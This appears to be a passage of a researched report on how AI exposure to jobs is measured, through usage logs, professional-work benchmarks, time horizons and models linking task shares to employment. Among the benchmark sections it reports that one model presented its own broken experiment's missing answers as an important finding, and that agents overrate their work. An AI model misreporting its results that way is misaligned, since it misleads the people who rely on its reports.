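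Such an imbalance distorts estimates of AI's effect on jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that developers' true exposure to AI is 60 per cent, clerks' is 20 per cent, and every 10 points of exposure cuts employment by 1 per cent. Developer jobs then fall by 6 per cent and clerk jobs by 2 per cent. A researcher who can't see true exposure uses a company's logs instead, which overstate exposure for occupations over-represented among the company's users and understate it for those under-represented.

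| Source of the score | Developers | Clerks | Estimated change in jobs per 10 points of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| True exposure | 60% | 20% | −1% |
| Company A (developers × 1.5, clerks × 0.5) | 90% | 10% | −0.5% |
| Company B (developers × 0.5, clerks × 2) | 30% | 40% | +4% |

With Company A's logs, the estimated job losses from AI are half their true size. With Company B's, AI seems to create jobs, because the occupation that lost more jobs has the lower score. Collecting more conversations from either company wouldn't help, because they would come from the same mix of users. Yin and Ogut rescale every score to the same spread before comparing them, which would remove Company A's error in this simple case but not Company B's.

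Their estimates use census survey data covering 13.1 million observations of American workers from 2015 to 2024, and compare changes in employment after 2022 across occupations. Using Claude's earliest consumer logs to measure exposure, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall of 0.12 percentage points in the chance of being employed. With the latest logs, the fall was 0.22 points, 1.9 times as large.

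The factor overstates how much the choice of logs matters, because some of the scores are plain shares of conversations while others follow Anthropic's formula. When Yin and Ogut kept the formula and changed only the date of the Claude logs, the estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, a factor of about 1.4, and the effect shrank in the later logs instead of growing.

Applying Anthropic's formula to consumer and enterprise logs separately produces estimates with opposite signs. All three consumer estimates were negative, from −0.08 to −0.10, and all three enterprise estimates were positive, from 0.02 to 0.06. None of the positive estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to say that the apparent job losses disappear with enterprise logs than that they become gains. Either result should worry researchers who planned to use only one set of logs, since both sets come from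 the same company and went through the same classifier.

Yin and Ogut propose correcting for this by dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation. In the invented example this works exactly, since 90 divided by 1.5 is 60 and 10 divided by 0.5 is 20. In the real data it shrank the employment estimate by 93 per cent for Anthropic's score and by 42 per cent for Microsoft's, whose users resemble the workforce more closely. It also cut the slope against the BLS projections from 0.70 to 0.38. The correction assumes that the people in an occupation who use Claude bring it roughly the tasks their colleagues do, which nobody can check with current data.

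The 93 per cent is probably too high. Observed exposure stops rising with further conversations once a task has a hundred observations. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, their score could stay at 75 per cent, but the correction would halve it. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers lead the corrected ranking, and Yin and Ogut note that a score based only on conversation shares would turn into a ranking of occupations by size. Some of the drop may come from replacing a measure of AI use with something closer to a measure of how many people do a job. The correction is good evidence that the original estimate is fragile, but much weaker evidence of what the right estimate is.

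### What a conversation leaves out

Logs are a good record of what a product's users do with it. They cover thousands of tasks, and companies can repeat the measurement every few months, which surveys and experiments can't easily match. Repetition matters because use changes quickly. Between the first and fifth releases of Claude data, 14 months apart, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking.

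Chat transcripts are much better at showing what people use AI for than whether the work was any good. Microsoft researchers had a language model judge whether the AI had completed each user's task, and its verdicts tracked users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But when people read transcripts from another collection of chats and made the same judgement, they barely agreed with one another (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A transcript ends before anyone runs the code or sends the letter, so it often can't show whether the work succeeded.

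Using AI for a task also doesn't imply a large time saving. Mouchel and colleagues found that 24 per cent of the tasks with counted Claude use were unexposed on their adjusted index. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping but consist mainly of other work. For example, Claude can write up a site inspection, but it doesn't shorten the inspection itself.

Matching conversations to tasks also introduces errors. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about the tasks they use AI for, and found that analyses of chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities. According to Yin and Ogut's account of the study, more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in occupations that employ 1.6 per cent of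 workers. The 5 per cent of tasks with the most AI use account for 57 per cent of use in the logs but 19 per cent in the survey. Workers can misremember what they used AI for, but memory errors are unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

Because the software matches on content, it also attributes work to people who didn't do it. Managers made up 23 per cent of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for 4 per cent of Claude sessions. Many of those managers were presumably writing, analysing data or coding. OpenAI has seen ChatGPT users do the same, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. A manager's request for a script raises the measured exposure of software developers, whether it replaces a developer's work or produces a script that nobody would otherwise have written.

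Counts of AI use leave out people who don't use it. In a column about their survey for the St. Louis Fed (2026), Bick and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent have at least half. Observed exposure gives a task the same credit whether one worker in twenty uses AI for it or nearly all of them do, so it can't distinguish a job that AI has changed from one where a few workers are trying it out.

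Work that software has taken over is the hardest to detect in usage data. Suppose an insurer replaces most of its help desk staff with software that runs on a model other than Claude. The calls would not appear in Claude's logs. The remaining staff would handle the difficult cases and may well use AI less than their former colleagues did. The occupation's score could then fall in the same year that most of its jobs disappeared.

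## Measuring task shares with benchmarks

Usage logs show what people use AI for, but seldom whether the results were good enough to use. Researchers can test this directly with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, by measuring the percentage of the work that an AI system completes successfully. That percentage can vary widely between benchmarks, though people often read it as the share of work that AI can automate. Two benchmarks of professional work appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and the best score was 48 per cent on one and 2.5 per cent on the other.

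### From a pass rate to a share

Take the hypothetical developer with a 40-hour week again, this time with invented test results. A benchmark covers coding, testing and documentation, which fill 16 of the 40 hours. An AI passes 80 per cent of the tests, and the developer's employer would accept half of the work that passes. The share of the week's work that the AI could do to the employer's standard is

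$$S = c \times p \times a = 0.40 \times 0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.16$$

Here $c$ is the share of working time that the tests cover, $p$ is the pass rate and $a$ is the fraction of passes that the employer would accept. The AI could do 6.4 hours of the week's work, or 16 per cent. Reporting the pass rate as the automatable share would overstate that share by a factor of five.

The 16 per cent covers only the work that the benchmark tests. Nobody has tested the AI on requirements, meetings, code review or operations, so the share of those 24 hours that it could automate is unknown and could be more than zero. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the developer's real tasks. Benchmark designers need tasks they can describe completely in writing and grade consistently, so they tend to leave out work where the hard part is finding out what the client wants. If the developer's real coding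 tasks are vaguer than the tests, 80 per cent is too high.

A pass rate also usually counts every test equally, however long the work takes, so it misleads in the same way as counting a job's tasks. An AI that passes eight one-hour tests and fails two eight-hour ones has passed 80 per cent of the tests but done a third of the work, measured in hours.

Some researchers go from benchmark scores to occupations without any of these steps. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) scored 236 occupations for their exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves. They gave AI a score for each O\*NET ability from published benchmarks. For example, they turned an accuracy of about 87 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into a score of 0.95 for written comprehension. They combined these scores with the importance of each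 task, a factor for whether an agent could finish it without handing over to a person, and an assumed rate of adoption. They conclude that 93.2 per cent of the occupations will pass their threshold for moderate risk in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2030.

This result is weak evidence about any of the 236 jobs, because exam questions aren't a sample of the work. The scores for judges are between 0.43 and 0.47, above the threshold of 0.35, although the benchmarks behind them didn't include running a trial. The handover factor depends mostly on keywords. A task loses credit if its description contains a word such as "negotiate" or "diagnose". Only one of the 15 tasks listed for sales representatives has such a word in its description, so the factor for that job averages 0.98, as if an agent could do nearly all of it without a person. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the keywords miss interpersonal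 work that the descriptions only imply.

### The cost of checking

An employer seldom knows in advance which of the AI's results are good, so someone has to check them all. Suppose that a task takes a person $H$ minutes, that checking the AI's attempt takes $R$ minutes, and that the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. A person who checks every attempt and redoes the failures from scratch spends, on average,

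$$E = R + (1-p)\,H$$

For a 120-minute task with 20 minutes of review, a success rate of 80 per cent gives an average time of 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 44 minutes. At 46 per cent the average is about 85 minutes, so an AI that completes nearly half of the tasks saves less than a third of the time. If the success rate is below $R/H$, here 17 per cent, review takes more time than the AI saves. Time spent writing instructions for the AI adds to the total in the same way as review.

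In the invented example, the developer has to check the AI's attempts at 16 hours of work to find the 6.4 hours' worth that is usable. If checking takes a sixth as long as doing the work, it takes 2.7 hours. The saving then falls from 6.4 hours to 3.7, or 9 per cent of the week.

OpenAI researchers did a similar calculation with measured times in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt at it. GPT-5 took under five minutes, about 90 times faster than the experts, but they rated only 39 per cent of its results as at least equal to a professional's. Someone who checked each result and redid the failures would work about 1.12 times as fast as someone who never used the AI.

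The formula underestimates the benefit of using AI when a failed attempt is a useful start, because fixing it can be much quicker than starting over. It overestimates the benefit when reviewers miss errors, because it leaves out the harm a mistake does once it reaches a customer. Which problem matters more depends on the work. A reviewer can spot a clumsy chart in seconds, but may need hours to find a wrong assumption in a tax return.

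### 48 per cent or 2.5 per cent

GDPval covers 44 occupations, including software development, in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that an expert made for it. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rated the AI's work better than or as good as the expert's. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6 per cent.

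The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. At launch, the best system's work was judged acceptable on 2.5 per cent of projects.

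The gap remains when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9 per cent of GDPval comparisons, but it completed only 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about 85 per cent on GDPval and 6.3 per cent on the freelance projects. The grading rules are also too similar to explain the gap, since both are based on whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

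Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models can do by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects require someone to operate professional software for 3D modelling, video or sound, and to look at or listen to the result. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was crude and untextured.

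Neither percentage measures the share of a job that AI can automate. GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, however many people work in it, and includes only occupations whose work is mainly digital. The Remote Labor Index covers work that people buy from freelancers, so it leaves out meetings, work with colleagues and looking after long-running systems. A company that wants to know how well AI can draft its reports would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio would learn more from the Remote Labor Index.

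In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to choose benchmark tasks by share of GDP, because AI's effects are uneven and anyone tracking the best models should test them where they matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare models on the most demanding work, but a GDPx score cannot be converted into a share of the economy's work, because the designers chose the fields for AI's likely impact there.

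### What a passing project costs

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the 2026 results. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of the projects to an acceptable standard, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 per cent. The best earlier model completed 4.17 per cent. An earlier figure of 16.1 per cent for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects. 新智元 reports that American export controls had interrupted the test, and that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the missing projects.

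The increase from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent reflects a better set-up as well as better models, so it doesn't measure how much the models alone improved. In the newer tests each AI had up to 24 hours per project, a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. The critic helped in these tests, because agents tend to overrate their own work. An employer could use the same arrangement, so the higher score is a fair measure of what AI can do.

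The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of AI use per project, and the 240 projects had earned the freelancers about $600 each on average. With a success rate of 15.8 per cent, it takes about six attempts to get one acceptable result. If every attempt had used the full $150, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, excluding any checking. The real figure is lower because many attempts didn't reach the limit, and an employer could save money by trying only the kinds of project that AI is good at. Still, a 15.8 per cent success rate doesn't imply that AI is the cheaper choice for 15.8 per cent of the work.

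Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, tuned so that its average verdict on older models matched the human one. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects when people passed 6.3 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3 per cent. A judge has to open the files in the right software and inspect them, which is what current agents are worst at. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated grader can therefore show which of two models is better, but its pass rates shouldn't be used to estimate the share of work that AI can automate.

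### Time horizons

The non-profit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, had skilled people do them and recorded the time they took. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each model the researchers fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

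$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $b$ sets how steeply success falls, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours doesn't mean that the AI can work by itself for five hours or that it reliably completes tasks of that length.

Turning a horizon into a share also requires knowing how long the tasks in a job are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker spends half the week on one-hour tasks and half on ten-hour tasks, and that $b$ is 1. An AI with a five-hour horizon would complete 83 per cent of the short tasks and 33 per cent of the long ones, or 58 per cent of the week's work. Doubling the horizon to ten hours would raise the total by 12 points, to 70 per cent. The next doubling would add less, because the AI would already complete most of the short tasks.

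Horizons have grown very fast. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* describes a jump from roughly two hours to nearly five during November 2025. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to make the model fail, which makes the benchmark least informative about the best models.

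The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which seems true of software but not of work in general. On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. Current models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can do some coding in minutes that takes a person hours. METR's researchers had warned that horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of task. We therefore can't infer from a five-hour horizon in software whether AI can do an architect's five-hour tasks.

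### Passing tests and merging code

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of programming work. Each task gives an AI the code of a real open-source project and a report of a bug or a missing feature. The AI changes the code and passes if the project's tests succeed. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, the best model solved about 2 per cent of the tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for fairness, reached nearly 80 per cent in November 2025. Scores have also risen on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives 80.3 per cent for Fable 5 in June 2026 and 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.5.

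Code that passes a project's tests may still not be usable, because the maintainers who decide which changes to include also care about readable code, documentation and new tests for the new behaviour. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on 18 issues from two large projects, taken from its earlier trial of developers working with AI. The issues had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR graded the agent's changes with the projects' tests and again by hand, as a reviewer would. The changes passed the tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of them was ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed.

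The agent fully automated none of the 18 issues, but it could still have saved time. If 26 minutes of repairs replace 78 minutes of work, the developer saves 52 minutes, less the time spent reading the AI's code. Eighteen issues are too few to estimate the share precisely, and the agent used a model from early 2025.

METR then made a larger comparison in March 2026, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes that AI systems had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this estimate for reviewers' general strictness and inconsistency, because the same maintainers accepted only about two-thirds of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. The comparison was a little unfair to the AI systems, which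 had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can respond to reviewers' comments.

Fable 5's 80 per cent can't simply be multiplied by this half to conclude that AI can do 40 per cent of programming, because the maintainers judged older models on a different set of tasks, and newer models may write code that more of them would accept. The tests also reject some correct code. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after it found this problem in many of the tasks that models kept failing. It also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which would inflate their scores.

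Even a perfect score would cover only part of the job. The tasks start from a written report in an established project, so somebody has already noticed the problem, described it and decided it was worth fixing. In the hypothetical developer's week, that work is part of the 12 hours of requirements and meetings.

### Agents on real work

Two organisations published tests on their own staff's work in November 2026. Such tests avoid some of the problems of artificial tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents finished the work that its researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure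 rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They presumably kept back tasks that they expected an agent to fail at, so agents would probably succeed at less than 46 per cent of all their two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The doubling understates the agents' improvement if researchers now delegate harder work than in March, and overstates it if they have learned to pick suitable tasks.

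The report also gives success rates by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Under the checking formula, a 120-minute task with 20 minutes of review would take a person about 45 minutes at the higher success rate and 110 minutes at the lower one, so an average over both kinds of work would be inaccurate for each.

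However, an attempt that an agent can't finish unaided isn't always wasted. The Rundown AI notes that in OpenAI's previous report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in. For tasks like these, the 85 minutes that the formula gives at 46 per cent is too high, because the person helped the agent instead of starting again. OpenAI's September success charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

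The two length bands allow a comparison with METR's time horizons. If three and six hours represent the bands, success rates of 46 and 35 per cent imply a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's curve. Eight months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for a leading model, about six times as long. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ and "without human intervention" is a demanding standard. But the gap is large, and in the direction one would expect if real assignments are messier than benchmark tasks.

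The agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, nearly five times the daily pay of the median American software developer. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers earn far more than the median developer, so this much use may well be worthwhile for OpenAI. An ordinary employer would have to be more selective about which tasks to give to agents.

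Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged AI by the standard it applies to its own employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described tests on tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Staff wrote a rubric listing what a good result must have and graded the AI's work against it. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

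Epoch warns that this doesn't mean AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its test runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models being tested. Anyone relying on that result would first have had to notice the error, which might take nearly as long as running the experiment.

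Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. Their predecessors had tied on Epoch's own tasks, while Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives them slightly different index scores, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, with Fable ahead on software. A combined benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to which model will do better in a particular office.

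No model passed any task, but the automatable share of the job isn't necessarily zero. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If designers drop each task once AI masters it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The failures are good evidence that the best models can't yet replace an Epoch researcher, but they don't show how much of the researcher's week the models could take over.

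### How far to trust a trend

Low scores on these benchmarks haven't lasted. The best AI systems went from solving 2 per cent of SWE-bench tasks to solving most of them in about two years, and when designers released harder versions, AI learned to pass those too. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about eight months, so anyone who took the original 2.5 per cent as a sign that AI posed little threat to freelancers would have had to reconsider within a year.

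Predicting such a score is much harder. Suppose the Remote Labor Index score keeps changing at the same pace for the following eight months, to about March 2027. If that means adding another 13 points, the score will be 29 per cent. If it means multiplying by six again, the score will be 100 per cent. If it means multiplying the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor as before, a common method for quantities that can't exceed 100 per cent, the score will be 58 per cent. The data so far can't show which of these is right, and part of the earlier rise came from a one-off improvement in the set-up.

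Weaknesses can also disappear quickly. The Center for AI Safety attributes many of agents' failures to their poor use of ordinary software, and that skill is improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

Time horizons have a longer record, going back to models from 2019, and have doubled roughly every seven months. METR's researchers calculated in 2025 that if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the same doubling time, the 14.5-hour horizon of February 2026 would reach 167 hours in about March 2028, slightly before that range, so progress has so far been at least as fast as forecast. But the researchers called the extrapolation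 naive, and an AI with a one-month horizon would still fail half of the month-long software tasks. The tests are also tidier than real projects.

Scores that give partial credit, like Epoch's, are especially hard to extrapolate to a share of tasks automated. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65 per cent, the model meets all ten about 1 per cent of the time. At 82 per cent it does so 14 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. In practice a model that meets one item is more likely to meet the next, so the early figures would be higher. The pattern should still hold, so partial scores can rise steadily for a long time while almost no work is fully automated, and then a lot of work can become fully automated within a few model releases.

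Professional tax work may be near the start of that curve. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on 50 tax assignments with a total of 1,789 client files, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95 per cent of the rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8 per cent of the time. Surge AI sells data to AI developers and has an interest in showing that models still need it, but a strict threshold is reasonable for tax returns, where one missed item can mean a penalty. The pass rate doesn't show whether failed attempts missed the threshold by one item or by half the rubric, so it isn't enough to conclude that accountants' jobs are safe for years.

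## From a share of tasks to a number of jobs

Even with a perfect measure of how much of a job's time AI can affect, a researcher forecasting employment would still need to know how much time AI saves, how prices change and how many more customers the lower prices attract. Under simple assumptions, one formula combines these steps, and the same share can lead to fewer jobs, no change or more jobs, depending on the other quantities.

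### The arithmetic

If AI affects a share $s$ of an occupation's working time and saves a fraction $c$ of that time, one unit of output, such as a software feature, takes $1-sc$ of the hours it used to. For the hypothetical developer, AI affects 20 of the 40 weekly hours and halves them, so $s$ and $c$ are both 0.5 and a feature takes 75 per cent as long as before.

If wages are the only cost and employers pass the whole saving on to customers, the price also falls to 75 per cent. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. With a constant elasticity, purchases change by a factor of $(1-sc)^{-e}$. Multiplying purchases by the hours each unit takes gives the change in employment from $N_0$ to $N_1$:

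$$\frac{N_1}{N_0}=(1-sc)\times(1-sc)^{-e}=(1-sc)^{1-e}$$

| Elasticity | Hours per feature | Features bought | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −25% | +15% | −13% |
| 1 | −25% | +33% | no change |
| 1.5 | −25% | +54% | +15% |

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the extra sales use up all the hours that AI saved, however large the share was.

The elasticity matters more when the saving is large. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the newsletter writer aleximas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers buy no more calculators than before, nine lose their jobs. By the formula, an elasticity of 0.8 would leave about six workers, and an elasticity of 1.2 would raise the number to about sixteen.

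### What the formula assumes

The 13 per cent fall in employment depends on every employer adopting AI. If employers use it on only half of the work it could affect, hours per feature fall by 12.5 per cent instead of 25, and employment falls by about 6 per cent.

The formula also treats labour as the only cost and AI as free. If wages make up half the cost of a product, a 25 per cent saving in labour lowers the price by only 12.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the 15 per cent gain in jobs becomes an 8 per cent loss, and employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.2. The result is the same if wages are the only cost but employers keep half the saving as profit. If employers pass on the full saving but AI costs a tenth of the old wage bill, the gain becomes a 4 per cent loss.

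The value of $c$ has to be an average over all the work, including the awkward cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, warns that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases are more expensive than average. If AI handles 80 per cent of reviews but the other 20 per cent take up half of the staff's hours, it saves at most half of those hours. The organisation may then spend the freed hours on more projects instead of cutting staff.

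The result is relative to what would have happened without AI. If demand for software grew by 2 per cent a year for other reasons, recorded employment would rise by about 6 per cent over ten years despite a 13 per cent loss from AI.

Finally, the elasticity has to fit the question, because a price cut by one firm raises its sales more than the same cut across the industry would. A firm that cuts its price before its rivals can take their customers. A study of firms that adopt AI may therefore find that their employment grows while their competitors' employment shrinks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found signs of this in American data. Food preparation jobs, which AI barely touched, lost employment share because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

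### When one task depends on another

The formula adds up time savings as if each task were separate, but in many jobs a failure in one task spoils the rest, as when a programmer's code only partly works. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to AI by multiplying the quality of the tasks instead of adding it.

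Take a job with four tasks, each of which the worker does at a quality of 1, so that output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI takes over two tasks at a quality of 0.8. The worker now has twice as long for each of the other two and, in the model, does them twice as well. Output rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 × 2 = 2.56. If the tasks were separate and AI did its half as well as the worker, output would only double. More generally, automating $k$ of $n$ tasks raises output if the AI's quality $\theta$, relative to the worker's original quality, satisfies

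$$\theta>\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{\frac{n-k}{k}}$$

In the example the threshold is 0.5, so AI could raise output even if it did the two tasks only slightly more than half as well as the worker.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because partial automation makes the remaining work more valuable and can raise workers' income. Jobs can still be lost, however. If customers respond to better work as they would to a lower price, the formula turns the 2.56 into a 38 per cent loss of jobs at an elasticity of 0.5, compared with 29 per cent for separate tasks. At an elasticity of 1.5, it gives a gain of 60 per cent instead of 41. O-ring production therefore magnifies the change in either direction for the same share. The size of the effect also depends on the strong assumption that doubling the time spent on a task doubles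 its quality, which may not hold for a consultant advising a client, for example.

The protection ends when AI can do the last task. aleximas argues that employers have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks. A $10 million system that automates one of a job's twenty tasks still leaves a worker to pay, but the same system can eliminate the job if that task is the only one left. On this view, long-haul truck drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, although exposure indices rank them the other way round. This is hard to turn into a score because the number of tasks in a job depends on how finely somebody divides it.

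### The order of the work

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that two jobs with the same steps can benefit very differently from AI if the steps come in a different order. In their model, a worker who gives AI a single step has to prompt it, check the result and try again until it succeeds. If AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the last one.

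One of their examples has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. With time counted in minutes, each suitable step takes 8 minutes by hand. Prompting and checking AI takes 6 minutes per attempt, and 70 per cent of attempts succeed, so AI takes 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes on average and doing the step by hand is faster. Each unsuitable step takes 6 minutes by hand and 11.7 with AI. If the two kinds of step alternate, the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both before the worker checks anything, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of 16. This cuts the total to 24.2 minutes, a saving of 13 per cent. Half of the steps suit AI in both versions, but at an elasticity of 0.5 no jobs are lost when the steps alternate and 7 per cent are lost when the suitable steps are adjacent.

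Chaining can also make an exposure score too low. In another example, three steps take a person 39 minutes. If the steps are judged one at a time, only the last is worth giving to AI, which cuts the total to 35.4 minutes. Giving AI all three and checking once takes 15.6 minutes, even though a person would do the middle step faster than AI. The model assumes that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. Demirer and colleagues say chaining would still save time if checking took somewhat longer, but the savings would be smaller.

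Their evidence combines the 2023 ratings with records of Claude use. People used AI for neighbouring steps far more often than chance would produce, and similar steps were more likely to be done with AI when the steps next to them were too. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for fewer of those steps when they were more scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the team used a language model to infer it. They found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order, which makes it less likely that the language model created the result.

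Time savings can arrive in jumps because chaining steps requires reliable AI. In a two-step example, raising the AI's success rate on the easier step from 50 to 92 per cent cuts the work from 14 minutes to a little over 10. Chaining the steps becomes worthwhile at about that point, and perfect reliability would cut the time to 4 minutes. A forecaster who extended the early trend would miss most of the saving.

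### Concentrated or spread out

Hampole and colleagues studied how AI's effect on an occupation depends on the way exposure is distributed among its tasks. They distinguish the average exposure $m$ from its concentration $C$, where $w_j$ is the weight of task $j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ is how much the technology for that task improves:

$$m=\sum_j w_j\varepsilon_j,\qquad C=\sum_j w_j(\varepsilon_j-m)^2$$

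If four equally important tasks each improve by 0.25, $m$ is 0.25 and $C$ is zero. If one task improves by 1 and the others not at all, $m$ is still 0.25 but $C$ is 0.19. In the second case workers can move their effort to the other three tasks, so their employer has more reason to keep them. A basic customer service chatbot, which affects most of the job, is closer to the first case, and software that files expense reports is closer to the second.

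To test this, they used CVs and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify the AI applications firms had built, then matched the applications to O\*NET tasks. Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5 per cent of their share of the firm's employment over five years. Concentration one standard deviation higher raised the share by about 7.5 per cent. To separate AI's effect from other reasons for a firm's growth, they used differences in the number of AI graduates from the universities where each firm usually recruited.

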